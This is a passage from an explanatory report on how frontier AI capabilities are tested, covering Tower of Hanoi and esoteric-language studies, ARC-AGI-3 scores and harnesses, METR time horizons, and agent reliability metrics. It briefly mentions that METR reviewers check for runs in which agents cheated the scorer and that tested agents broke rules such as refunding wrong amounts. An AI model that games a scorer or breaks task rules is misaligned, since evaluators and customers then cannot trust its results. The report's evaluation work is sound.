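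Older networks had similar trouble. An and Du recount that when Lake and Baroni introduced SCAN in 2018, they tested recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Those networks learned the training commands well but failed badly on new combinations of familiar words, so it is hard to attribute the general weakness to attention. In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported that a network trained specifically to combine things in new ways could do so about as systematically as people, which suggests that training can overcome at least some of the weakness.

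Some design changes have also helped. An and Du mention the Compositional Program Generator, which combines neural networks with explicit symbolic rules and gets perfect scores on tests of this kind from far fewer examples. This is a success for a rival approach, but it is suited to the tests' tidy grammar, which ordinary business documents lack.

The two-step questions come closest to isolating the effect of architecture. According to Venuto and Venuto, Wang and colleagues found that a transformer whose layers share the same weights can answer the held-out questions that an ordinary one gets wrong. This makes sense because a fact learned in one layer is then available in all of them. So the standard design does contribute to this failure, even though better training data can also fix it. Since the model that succeeds is still a transformer, the result is stronger evidence that a modified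 transformer could be enough than that the field needs to replace it.

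## Tests of leading models on unfamiliar problems

Outsiders can't choose what GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 sees in training, as they can with a small transformer of their own. Anyone who wants to see how such a model copes with something unfamiliar has to build the unfamiliarity into the test. Testers have four common ways of doing so:

| Design | Why the answer shouldn't be in the training data | Main difficulty |
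|---|---|---|
| Change a known problem | The model may have met the original, but not this version | The change may be too slight, or may make the problem harder as well as newer |
| Use a rare formal language | Hardly anyone has written anything in it | The language may be hard for everybody |
| Invent a game | Nobody outside the test team has played it | The format becomes familiar after publication |
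| Set an unsolved problem | Nobody knows the answer | Most attempts fail, and someone has to check each claimed success |

Researchers use unfamiliar problems to avoid contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, describe two attempts to measure how much familiarity helps. Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared models' scores on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems, with their scores on a new set of the same kind, and found gaps of up to 8%. Gupta and colleagues (2024) changed only the order of the answers in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and accuracy fell by up to 13%. The first result suggests that some models' training data included the old problems. The second could have another cause, such as a tendency to favour certain positions in a list. The models kept most of their accuracy in both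 studies, so memorised answers probably explain only a small part of it.

### Towers of Hanoi and an impossible river crossing

A tester can also change a known problem by making it bigger, as Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of $n$ discs needs at least $2^n-1$ moves, which is 7 for three discs, 127 for seven and 1,023 for ten. The rules stay the same at every size, and a simulator can check each move. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging blocks.

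The team compared reasoning models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, with versions that answer without a long chain of thought. The plain versions did about as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Both kinds scored zero past a certain size, which Claude had reached by ten discs on the Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began writing shorter chains of thought, though they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt barely helped. The team concluded that reasoning models are limited in exact computation and fail to use explicit algorithms.

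Alex Lawsen replied within days in a short comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He later described it as partly a joke, and it contains some mistakes, but its two main objections are serious. One is that the longest solutions need more tokens than the models could write, and that models sometimes wrote that they were stopping for this reason. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, the models he tried could write it. His other objection is that Apple's team scored the models as failing on river crossings that have no solution, which are those with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three.

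The first objection, about the token limit, explains failures on the tallest towers but not the collapse at ten discs. If each move takes about ten tokens, ten discs need about 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that Claude could use, while fifteen discs need about 330,000. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues came to a similar view in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They asked for the solution a few moves at a time to keep each reply short, and models still had trouble at around eight discs. But when they used only solvable river crossings, models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

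So the river result came from a faulty test, while the tower result reflects a real weakness, which may be just the accumulation of small errors that Dziri and colleagues described. If a model gets 99.9% of its moves right, it will solve the tower with seven discs 88% of the time but with ten discs only 36% of the time, because $0.999^{127}\approx 0.88$ and $0.999^{1023}\approx 0.36$. Such errors matter much less when a model can write and run a short program.

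The impossible crossing puzzles also show how a faulty test question can penalise the right behaviour, since the best answer was that no solution exists. Similarly, an invoice agent should report when a supplier's records can't be reconciled.

### Familiar problems in Brainfuck

Writing a program helps only if the model can use a suitable language. Sharma and Chopra asked models to solve 80 programming problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest rising sequence in a list, in five languages that almost nobody uses. Each language can in principle express any algorithm that Python can, but few training examples exist, and companies have no commercial reason to train models for these languages.

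Brainfuck, the best-known esoteric programming language, has eight commands, half of which move along a row of cells or change a cell's value by one. The code `[->+<]` adds the number in the current cell to the next cell. While the current cell isn't zero, it subtracts one, steps right, adds one and steps back. In Befunge-98, execution moves around a two-dimensional grid of instructions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count as code. Unlambda builds every program out of a few basic functions, and Shakespeare programs look like the scripts of plays.

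The five models were GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. The prompt included the language's documentation, and a solution counted only if its output was exactly right in six hidden tests. In another condition, the model had up to five attempts and could read the error message or wrong output from each one before trying again.

| Language | Public repositories tagged on GitHub | Best model, documentation only | Best model, with feedback from running the code |
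|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% | – |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 6.2% | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

All the solved problems came from the easiest of four levels. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average, and having a second model criticise the code worked no better than plain feedback.

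Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap between 100% and 11.2% to the languages being outside the training distribution. That is probably part of the explanation, but models did best in Befunge-98 and solved no problems in Whitespace, even though Whitespace has more repositories. The languages' inventors also made them awkward on purpose, as the paper acknowledges, and someone fluent in Python would work slowly in them too. A fairer test would use a rare language that people find easy. Wang and colleagues came closer to this with languages derived from Python. In one of these, Pyth, examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%, so models seem to carry over some of their knowledge when a new language resembles one they know.

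The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. GPT-5.4's programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 usually ran, and they typically used the right kind of algorithm but implemented it with a mistake, such as stopping one cell too far along. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its programs failed before they could start. Its Whitespace programs often contained visible characters, even though the documentation it was given ruled them out. A company might worry more about this failure to follow documentation than about the scores, because it would expect an agent to read and follow unfamiliar rules.

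The test also capped each response at 32,000 tokens, which might be tight for a model that reasons at length. None of the conditions let a model build a helper program first, such as a translator from a simpler language into Brainfuck, as a sensible programmer might. All five models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and Sharma and Chopra expect scores to rise as models improve.

### Games without instructions

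François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests use newly invented puzzles. In the first version, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its tasks require several steps of reasoning. A typical task takes a person about 300 seconds, compared with 30 in the first version. More than 400 untrained people tried the tasks to make sure that every task was solvable. Official scores come from tasks that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps private.

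Language models that answer without reasoning first still do badly even on ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 puzzle set, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Reasoning models now solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% on the first set and 95.8% on the second in ARC Prize's *Results* list from November 2026.

The foundation doubts that all of this is skill with unfamiliar problems. The private tasks resembled the public ones, so a developer could use a model to generate millions of similar tasks, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. The foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. Part of its evidence is a Gemini 3 Deep Think chain of thought that included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC assigns those colours to 3 and 6, but the prompt contained only numbers and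 never mentioned ARC. The model had clearly learned the format in training, though this doesn't show that its training data included any private task.

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to be harder to prepare for. Each task is a small game on a 64-by-64 grid, which the player controls with a few keys and clicks. The player has to work out the controls and the aim without instructions, then win a series of levels that combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and similarities to existing games. They also treated two games as too alike if a single program could solve both with half the code that two separate programs would need. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The rest are private, with 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a competition. The private games are harder and mostly rely on different mechanics.

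The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people who are also playing for the first time. If the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the model takes $a_l$, the score for the level is

$$S_l=\left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

with a cap for levels that the model finishes much faster than people do. An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. Suppose that people need ten actions for each of five levels, and a model finishes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.06, and its score for the game is $(1\times1+2\times0.25+3\times0.06)/15$, or about 11%. Thinking costs nothing in this system, because only moves in the game count as actions.

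The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person scores 100%. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the foundation's selection rule makes an average well below 100% likely.

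### What the model keeps between moves

The scores of commercial models rose very quickly during 2026:

| Month | Model | Score on private games | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |

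(Early news reports gave lower figures for March. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, under an earlier version of the scoring rules.)

Astra's two scores come from the same games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the record gets too long, the adapter condenses earlier material instead of dropping it, a process called compaction.

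OpenAI had complained about this in July. It found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. With its reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Some coverage compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus was tested on the harder private games.

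Chollet accepted much of the complaint. He says in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that a harness made for the benchmark is off limits, but general settings available to every customer are fair as long as testers report them and their cost. The foundation had seen a purpose-built harness from Duke University raise Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but leave it at 0% on another.

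ARC Prize now publishes results from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter because they have different uses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so it is better for comparing models. The Provider Adapter is closer to the product a customer would use. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harness had changed as well as the model.

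It is unclear which part of the adapter helped most. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. If the "none" setting turned off private reasoning, the adapter would have had little of it to preserve, and the gain must have come mostly from a fuller record of the game. But the setting may leave some reasoning on. In the Standard harness, Astra oddly scored higher with effort set to "none" (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%).

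The comparison gives some support to Greg Brockman's view that memory needn't be stored in the weights. Software outside the model accounted for most of the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%. Jerry Tworek could reply that each of these games is short enough for compaction to handle, whereas a job lasts for years.

### Practice or generalisation?

Astra worked out the rules of games it had presumably never played, whatever the harness. It invented a compact shorthand in its notes for objects, positions and planned moves. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and acknowledges that it was wrong. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from before the launch, predicted that success would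 need new capabilities in exploration, planning, memory and choosing goals; if so, models acquired them within about six months.

ARC Prize calls the result a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization". It doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it said when it launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, so they leave out much of the disorder of real work. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where Astra still scored well below 100%.

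Other companies soon caught up. By 22 November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. ARC Prize doesn't specify the harness for these scores, but it lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, so they are comparable with the Provider Adapter result.

This fast rise may have happened because models became better at working out unfamiliar systems in general, or because developers trained them on so many small puzzle games that a new one is no longer very unfamiliar. Companies have known the format since the launch and have had a strong incentive to train models for it. The private games offer some protection, but every test of a commercial model sends them to its developer's servers, so the foundation acknowledges a small risk of leaks. There is no public evidence that any company has trained on the private games.

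The best evidence for the second explanation concerns Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports the model's record on ARC-AGI-3 alongside its score on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 matched Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in another game that combined rules in a less usual way. Ning says this pattern is to be expected after training on data from the genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The pattern also resembles the result from small transformers, which handled familiar operations well and new combinations badly. However, this evidence comes from one person's benchmark and from a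 model that Astra has since overtaken.

ARC Prize's own list also suggests that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 may not reflect a general ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. If the ability were general, the ARC-AGI-3 scores would probably be higher. But ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration and memory as well as reasoning, so the gap may have other causes.

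Researchers disagree about what made the games hard. The foundation argues that seeing the grid wasn't the obstacle, because a good harness could raise a model's score to 97.1% on one game without changing how the grid looked to it. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) takes the opposite view in its subtitle, "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". Its entry officially scored 16.53 on the hidden competition games, where entries have nine hours and no network access, and so can't call on a commercial model. If perception was the main problem for earlier models, part of the rise in scores reflects better reading of grids, which would matter less for invoices than better planning would.

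Both explanations are probably true to some extent. Astra could not have stored the solution to a private game it had never seen, so it must have worked out at least some of it. Even a perfect score on more of the same games would not show how far that ability extends beyond small, rule-bound games. The speed of the change is perhaps the most relevant fact for the argument about architecture. In March, scores below 1% looked like evidence that transformers lacked something. By September, better training and a better harness had apparently supplied most of what was missing, unless Astra's unconfirmed looped design contributed more than Sebastian Raschka thinks.

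### Problems that nobody has solved

A model can't have memorised the answer to an unsolved mathematical problem. It may still have read about a method that solves it, perhaps in a paper on another topic, but finding and applying such a method is a large part of what mathematicians do.

Testers who use unsolved problems have to be careful about what counts as unsolved. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a database of them. In a January 2026 study summarised by Sharma and Chopra, Feng and colleagues at Google applied a Gemini system to 700 problems that the database listed as open. The system found solutions to 13, of which eight had already been published and five seemed to be new. Both kinds of result are useful, but only the five new solutions, 0.7% of the 700, are evidence of original reasoning.

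Epoch AI, a research organisation, has a smaller set of 68 open Erdős problems in its FrontierMath series. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget. This is striking because mathematicians had been unable to solve them, but a success rate of about 3% is low for anyone who needs a particular problem solved. The fixed budget makes the result easier to interpret than a company's announcement of its best success, because readers can see how many attempts failed.

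OpenAI's own claims are much larger. It says that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about covering a network with loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. In October 2026 the company also published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include a proof in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. OpenAI says that the rest could contain errors. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement in each Lean proof matches the claim in the manuscript. The other manuscripts need ordinary expert review, which will take a long time for so many papers.

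These results show what models can do at their best. Someone with a reliable checker can run a model a thousand times, discard 999 failures and publish the one proof that passes. That proof is as sound as one found on the first try. Much the same is true of programs checked by a good set of tests. ARC-AGI-3 is stricter because every move counts, but a model can still test ideas in its reasoning without using a move, and the game shows when a level has been won.

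An agent that pays invoices can reason at length before it pays, but the first payment may be irreversible, and a fraudulent supplier won't report the mistake.

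## How reliability is measured, and how it falls with task length

An agent that gets each step of a job right 99 times in 100 can still fail most jobs that have a hundred steps. A company that wants to run an agent unsupervised needs to know how fast the agent's success rate falls as jobs get longer. According to one well-known argument, a language model's success rate must fall exponentially. Measurements of real agents, mostly on software tasks, only partly support this.

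### LeCun's argument about compounding errors

Yann LeCun aims the argument at autoregressive models, which write a sequence one token at a time and build each token on the earlier ones. His formula is the one that Dziri and colleagues used for calculations with many steps, applied to tokens. If each token has an independent probability $e$ of introducing an error that the model can't undo, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

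$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

At an error rate of 1%, the chance is again 37% for 100 tokens, but only about one in 23,000 for 1,000 tokens. Better training can lower $e$, but the chance still falls exponentially with the number of tokens. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that LeCun was still making this argument in September 2025.

Few people dispute the algebra of compounding errors. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on Stanford's computer science site, accepts it but asks whether errors in real systems are independent and permanent. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Critics usually reject the other assumption, that errors are permanent. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are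 doomed*, an online discussion, points out that a model that writes out its reasoning can notice and correct a wrong intermediate answer, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise along the way.

If a model makes errors on 1% of steps but catches and repairs 90% of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting mistake. Its chance of getting through 100 steps then rises from 37% to about 90%. The chance still falls exponentially with task length, reaching 37% at 1,000 steps, so the repairs allow tasks ten times longer at the same success rate.

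When failed attempts do no harm, checking the whole result works just as well. An agent with a 37% chance of success per attempt succeeds about 90% of the time if it gets five independent attempts and a perfect test of the finished work.

Some indirect evidence also suggests that models can often recover from errors. Reasoning models solve problems with chains of thought of 10,000 tokens or more. Without any recovery, a model would need an error rate below 0.007% per token to get half of such answers right. Such a low rate is possible, but the chains contain visible corrections, as in Sebastian Raschka's example of the model that tries 5 and 5 before it finds 3 and 7.

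### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, has the best-known measurements of how AI systems' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and keeps its results on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR uses tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals with about five years' experience to do the task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then connects each model to a harness and launches six independent runs per task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated the scorer. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

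$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs to do the task, $P(t)$ is the agent's predicted chance of success, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls. At $t=h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

A 16-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. For long tasks, METR has in mind jobs such as debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes the next problem. A thousand one-hour sums wouldn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because many workers could split them up. The human times are those of people new to the project, and an employee who already knew it would probably be quicker.

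### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for METR's data. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive element:

$$P(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has about a 0.07% chance per minute of making a mistake that causes the task to fail. Its chance of success falls from 50% on a 16-hour task to 25% on a 32-hour task.

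The horizon $t$ for any success rate $p$ solves $2^{-t/h}=p$, so $t=h\log_2(1/p)$. For 80%, $\log_2(1/0.8)$ is 0.322, so the 16-hour agent has an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours. For 99%, the factor is 0.0145 and the horizon is about 14 minutes. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by roughly ten, so at 99.9% it is under a minute and a half.

METR's measurements show a steeper early fall than this:

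| Model | 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | 80% horizon on Ord's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original suite) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at least 5 h 09 min |

Ord's model fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet well, which was the best model when he wrote. It is off by more than a factor of three for Opus 4.5. The calculated gap is smaller for Mythos Preview, but it is a minimum because METR has no upper limit for that model's 50% horizon.

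Ord has since withdrawn the constant rate. By February 2026 Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's data. It has the form $P(t)=2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$. If $\kappa=1$, this is Ord's original model; if $\kappa$ is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as the task goes on. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports, Hamilton got values below 1 for every model, clustered around 0.6. For a 16-hour horizon, the change matters most at high reliability:

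| | Constant failure rate | Weibull with κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% horizon | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Success on a 64-hour task | 6% | 20% |

As an illustration, if these curves held for invoices that take a clerk 14 minutes each, the agent would mishandle 10 out of 1,000 invoices on the constant-rate curve and about 53 on the other.

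METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as METR's. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". This is an important gap in the evidence, because much useful work needs at least 99% reliability.

People's success rates seem to fall more slowly. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. At a constant failure rate, only 0.4% would have succeeded at 12 hours. (Ord's 2025 paper gives 6.25%, but his formula gives 0.4%, which strengthens his point.) Hamilton's $\kappa$ for people is about 0.37. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. LeCun's argument assumes that machines are weak at much the same thing. But Ord also notes that the human figures combine people of different ability, which alone would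 flatten the curve.

### Where the measurements run out

METR says that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used for Mythos Preview. To estimate a model's horizon, testers need tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it completes, and the best models now complete nearly all the tasks in the suite. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite has few very long tasks, and that more of the human completion times for those tasks are guesses. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes Cotra's colleague David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

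Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to include uncertainty in the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

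High reliability also takes many trials to measure. An agent that made no mistakes in 300 independent tries could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 flawless tries. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis, found another problem with short tasks: their difficulty for AI hardly changes as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. This range includes the 14-minute horizon in Ord's model.

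METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% ones. If the 50% horizon doubles every four months, Ord's original model implies that the 99% horizon will reach today's 50% horizon in about two years. With $\kappa=0.6$, it would take about three and a half years. Both figures assume the trend continues.

The tasks are also more forgiving of mistakes than many real ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones, and the most relevant is that very few of METR's tasks are "punishing". An agent that can undo its mistakes will have a longer horizon than one that can't, even if both use the same model.

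METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Longer tasks should make high time horizons easier to estimate, but a single time horizon can't describe an agent that does well at long programming tasks and badly at choosing what to test.

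OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how agents performed on tasks from the company's own research rather than a benchmark. In October, their estimated success rate was 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If agents were equally likely to fail at every point in a task, doubling its length would square the success rate, to about 21%. Success again fell more slowly than Ord's original model predicts, although the longer tasks may have been of a different kind.

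### Succeeding every time

An average success rate can describe two very different agents. Suppose an erratic agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while a selective one always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both average 90%. Testers can tell them apart with pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed:

$$\text{pass}^k=\mathbb{E}\left[p^k\right]$$

where $p$ is the agent's success rate on one task and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over tasks. For eight attempts, the erratic agent scores 43% and the selective one 90%. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and on that measure the erratic agent looks almost perfect. A mathematician with a proof checker may care mainly about pass@k. A company that handles the same kind of refund every day needs pass^k, and would much prefer the selective agent, because it can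 learn which refunds to leave to staff.

Testers estimate pass^k by counting combinations. If five of six runs succeed, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 67%. Squaring the observed success rate would give 69%, and that method slightly overestimates pass^2 on average.

Real agents fall between the two extremes. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and succeeded on some attempts but not others on the rest. This variation was much more damaging in the bookkeeping tests by Benchek and colleagues, where the agent had to meet every grading criterion.

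Repeated runs also help show whether failure rates really fall during a task, because mixing easy and hard tasks can create the appearance of a fall. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 2 hours and half have a half-life of 32 hours. The average success rate at two hours is 73%. A constant failure rate would then predict 28% at eight hours, but the actual average is 45%. Nearly all the successes at eight hours are on the easier tasks, so the failure rate seems to drop even though it is constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve like METR's is compatible with a constant failure rate within every task whenever $\beta$ is 1 or less. No value of $\beta$ can rule out a failure rate that rises as a task goes on.

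At a constant failure rate, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete an equally hard two-hour task once. The two short runs are more likely to succeed if failures become more likely later in a task, and the long run is if they become less likely. At a constant failure rate, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs would be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4.

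In METR's original data, Zhao's test suggests a rising failure rate for all five leading models, the opposite of Ord's revised view. In the enlarged suite, whether the rate rises depends on how METR obtained the human times. The test also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that continues, and Zhao accepts that the result may only show that human time is a rough guide to difficulty. Experiments that vary the length of the same task could settle the question.

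### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues separately measured four dimensions of reliability, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency (whether repeated runs agree), robustness (whether small changes worsen performance), predictability (whether the agent's confidence matches its results) and safety (how often the agent breaks rules, and how badly). They split these into twelve metrics and tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

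The models attempted 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers had dropped 24 other airline tasks because they contained errors. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time. Afterwards, they asked each agent how confident it was.

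They found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Models usually coped with broken tools, but many still did worse when a request was reworded. The newest models broke fewer rules. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Models also became better calibrated, but on GAIA they got no better at telling their successes from their failures, and some recent models got worse.

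Consistency improved least, partly because of how Rabanser and colleagues scored it. For a task with success rate $p$, the score is $(2p-1)^2$, so an agent that fails all five attempts scores 1, while an agent that succeeds on four of them scores 0.36. A model therefore loses points for consistency when it goes from always failing a task to completing it most of the time. The team chose this deliberately, because an agent that always fails at the same tasks is easier to manage. But it means that agents can become much more useful while their consistency scores improve slowly.

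They also used one harness for each benchmark. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came before GPT-6 Astra, so some of the gap may have closed since. They point out that no current agent is close to perfect on realistic tasks, in response to the objection that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable. Pan and colleagues would add two dimensions for agents that act on the world: whether someone can undo the damage, and whether someone can keep the agent under control. These may matter more than consistency for an agent that pays invoices.

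### What the curves show about architecture

These measurements all describe complete agents. METR chooses a harness for each model and adjusts it on practice tasks before the test. Training also affects the result, since a model trained to check its own work will recover from more errors, even with the same layers. On METR's suite, the 50% horizon rose from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview in little more than a year. As far as outsiders know, both are transformers. If the architecture limits task length, these models had not reached that limit.

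Such a limit might show up more clearly in the shape of the curve. Ord notes that $\kappa$ stayed near 0.6 as models improved, while the overall failure rate fell. This could reflect a lasting difference between transformers and people, who have a lower $\kappa$, but mixing easy and hard tasks can also produce it. Nobody has measured a comparably strong agent with a different architecture.

Training more easily explains the uneven progress that Rabanser and colleagues found. They suspect that developers deliberately trained for calibration and safety, the two areas that improved most. Consistency may be harder to train for, or developers may not have tried very hard.

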